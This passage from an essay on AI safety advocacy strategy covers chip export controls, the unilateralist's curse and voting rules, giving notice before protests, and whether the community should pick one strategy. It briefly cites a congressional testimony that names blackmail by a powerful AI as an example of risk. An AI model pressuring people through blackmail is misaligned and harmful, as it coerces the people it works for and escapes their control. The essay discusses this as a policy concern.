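Advocates could also give up arguments that help their own strategy by damaging someone else's. Qian objects to one example, the practice of calling chip controls "AI safety." Anthropic's Jack Clark gave another when he asked a House committee for stronger chip controls and more government testing of models. Clark (2025) described blackmail as an example of the risk from powerful AI and concluded that "we can manage it at home, but can't manage it in China." This supports both requests, but a halt campaigner has to explain why the risk can't be managed at home, and a treaty supporter has to explain why the United States should rely on a partner that can't manage it.

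Sometimes a less harmful argument is available. A heading on the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's website reads "AI Chips Decide the AI Race". The same page reports that American chips have turned up in Russian military equipment and that smugglers have taken others to Iran. Those facts justify tracking chips whether or not there is a race. But the race may be what persuades China hawks in Congress, whose votes the Action Fund needs.

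Asking people to avoid an argument can also mean asking them to hide what they think. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* expresses a sincere belief that the controls reduce the risk of extinction, and would also count protection from mass surveillance and other human rights abuses as AI safety. Leahy and Gabe accused insiders of concealing their views for the sake of influence, and a rule against awkward arguments would encourage more concealment. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* advises colleagues to be open about who loses from chip controls and, if they can, to live in China and listen more than they talk. This advice is easier to follow than such a rule because it doesn't require anyone to give up a belief.

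### Asking before acting

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people in this situation should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the curse. They can share what they know, hold a vote, or imagine how a vote would go. In 1974, for example, American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The moratorium held until participants at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety guidelines in February 1975.

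A vote isn't always necessary. Suppose each of the ten groups still has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a harmful campaign, but only a 50% chance of approving a good one, because good campaigns can also be hard to recognise.

| Rule | Chance that a harmful campaign goes ahead | Chance that a good campaign goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any group may act alone | 65% | 99.9% |
| One other group must agree | 26% | 99% |
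| Two other groups must agree | 7% | 95% |
| Six of the ten must agree | 0.01% | 38% |

Requiring a campaigner to have two allies prevents most harmful campaigns and few good ones, while requiring a majority vote would block most good ideas that are hard to recognise. These results again assume that people judge independently. If a campaigner consults only two friends who think as she does, their agreement is weak evidence that the campaign is a good idea.

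Critics think that any such norm does more harm than good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that loyalty to friends, fear of punishment and the need for funding already discourage people from acting alone. It lists people who did good by defying those around them, such as Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery. Bostrom and colleagues concede that mavericks began much of what people now call progress. They raise the hard case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War and would probably have lost a vote among the people with access to them. Jacob Coxon might likewise have lost a vote among his colleagues at Anthropic before he resigned and warned the public.

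Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a vote could include outsiders, which might have let Ellsberg's leak go ahead. But they also note that a vote among only those who could act will favour action, because people who think an action is a bad idea seldom acquire the means to do it. For example, few think tanks that dislike marches know how to organise one, so most would be left out of such a vote on whether to march.

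A reader of the LessWrong essay proposed a compromise: "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." The reader also warned that if most people get their opinion from one guru, an apparent majority is just one opinion counted many times. This is a serious worry where a handful of funders support most groups.

Coordination can also look like a conspiracy. The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* reports that some executives and investors think the big labs' warnings could protect those labs from smaller competitors. If campaigners, labs and donors met privately to agree on who would say what, their opponents would have a more convincing accusation to make. Leicht already thinks that safety groups act in lockstep too often.

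Groups could avoid most of this by giving notice instead of asking permission. If a campaign tells lab safety staff and the organisers of talks with China a week before a protest, they have time to object or prepare a response, and they can still criticise it in public. PauseAI has already coordinated a campaign across 12 of its national groups. Giving notice to people with a different strategy takes more trust, since they might pass the plans on.

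### Should the community pick one strategy?

All four remedies assume that the strategies should continue side by side, but some people think at least one of them should stop. In October 2025 Tegmark divided the community into those who want to "race to superintelligence safely" and those who don't want to race at all. He had invited the heads of all the American frontier labs to sign the new statement, and none did, although Amodei, Altman and Hassabis had signed the one on extinction risk in 2023. He concluded that people who agreed about the danger were pursuing opposite policies, and that the public needed to know it. A supporter commented that the old alliance had lumped together people who want to prevent superintelligence, at least for now, and people who don't. On this view, spending money to help a lab or a country win the race safely is harmful.

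Another commenter described a third group, who are unsure whether anyone can align superintelligence or stop the race and so want both efforts to have enough resources. Someone replied that this group was "fake" because almost nobody who claimed to belong to it worked that way, but admitted they weren't very confident. An OpenAI employee disagreed with the statement because he thought it was too vague to make good law, but he encouraged any colleagues who wanted to sign it to do so.

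The most detailed answer is *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, by a pessimist about alignment who was moving into work on stopping the race. Plan 1 is to stop the race through international coordination, and Plan 2 is to make superintelligence go well if the race continues. The writer says the two "are not opposed to each other". Plan 2 gets far more money, so an extra pound may do more good in Plan 1, even by the standards of someone who prefers Plan 2. The writer also fears that asking people to take sides will push sincere safety researchers towards colleagues who want status and have talked themselves into racing.

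One commenter answered that there is a direct trade-off, since people who aren't trying to stop the race and think alignment is going well will want to go faster. Another listed reasons a sincere person might oppose a pause, including the risk that it becomes less stable over time. The writer had asked only whether a successful halt would be worse than no halt, but Alexander's objection to SURA is about a halt campaign that fails after weakening the labs' safety teams. The argument from neglected funding doesn't answer that objection.

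Others have wanted to concentrate on a different strategy. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, written while he worked at OpenAI, Ngo defended the community's focus on technical alignment and warned about the risks of public advocacy. A reader replied that one could argue just as strongly against technical research, on the grounds that it makes slow progress and achieves too little. In American politics, the case for concentration is that Democrats will lead on regulating technology and can't win without unions and child safety groups, so safety donors should join that coalition or spend their money elsewhere. Leicht takes this seriously but thinks extra money achieves little in a contest where the other side can spend too.

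A single donor or organisation can follow any of this advice, but the community as a whole can't, because the people who want it to choose one strategy disagree about which. If each of them persuaded their own supporters, there would be fewer people in the middle who talk to both sides, and the strategies would conflict as much as before.
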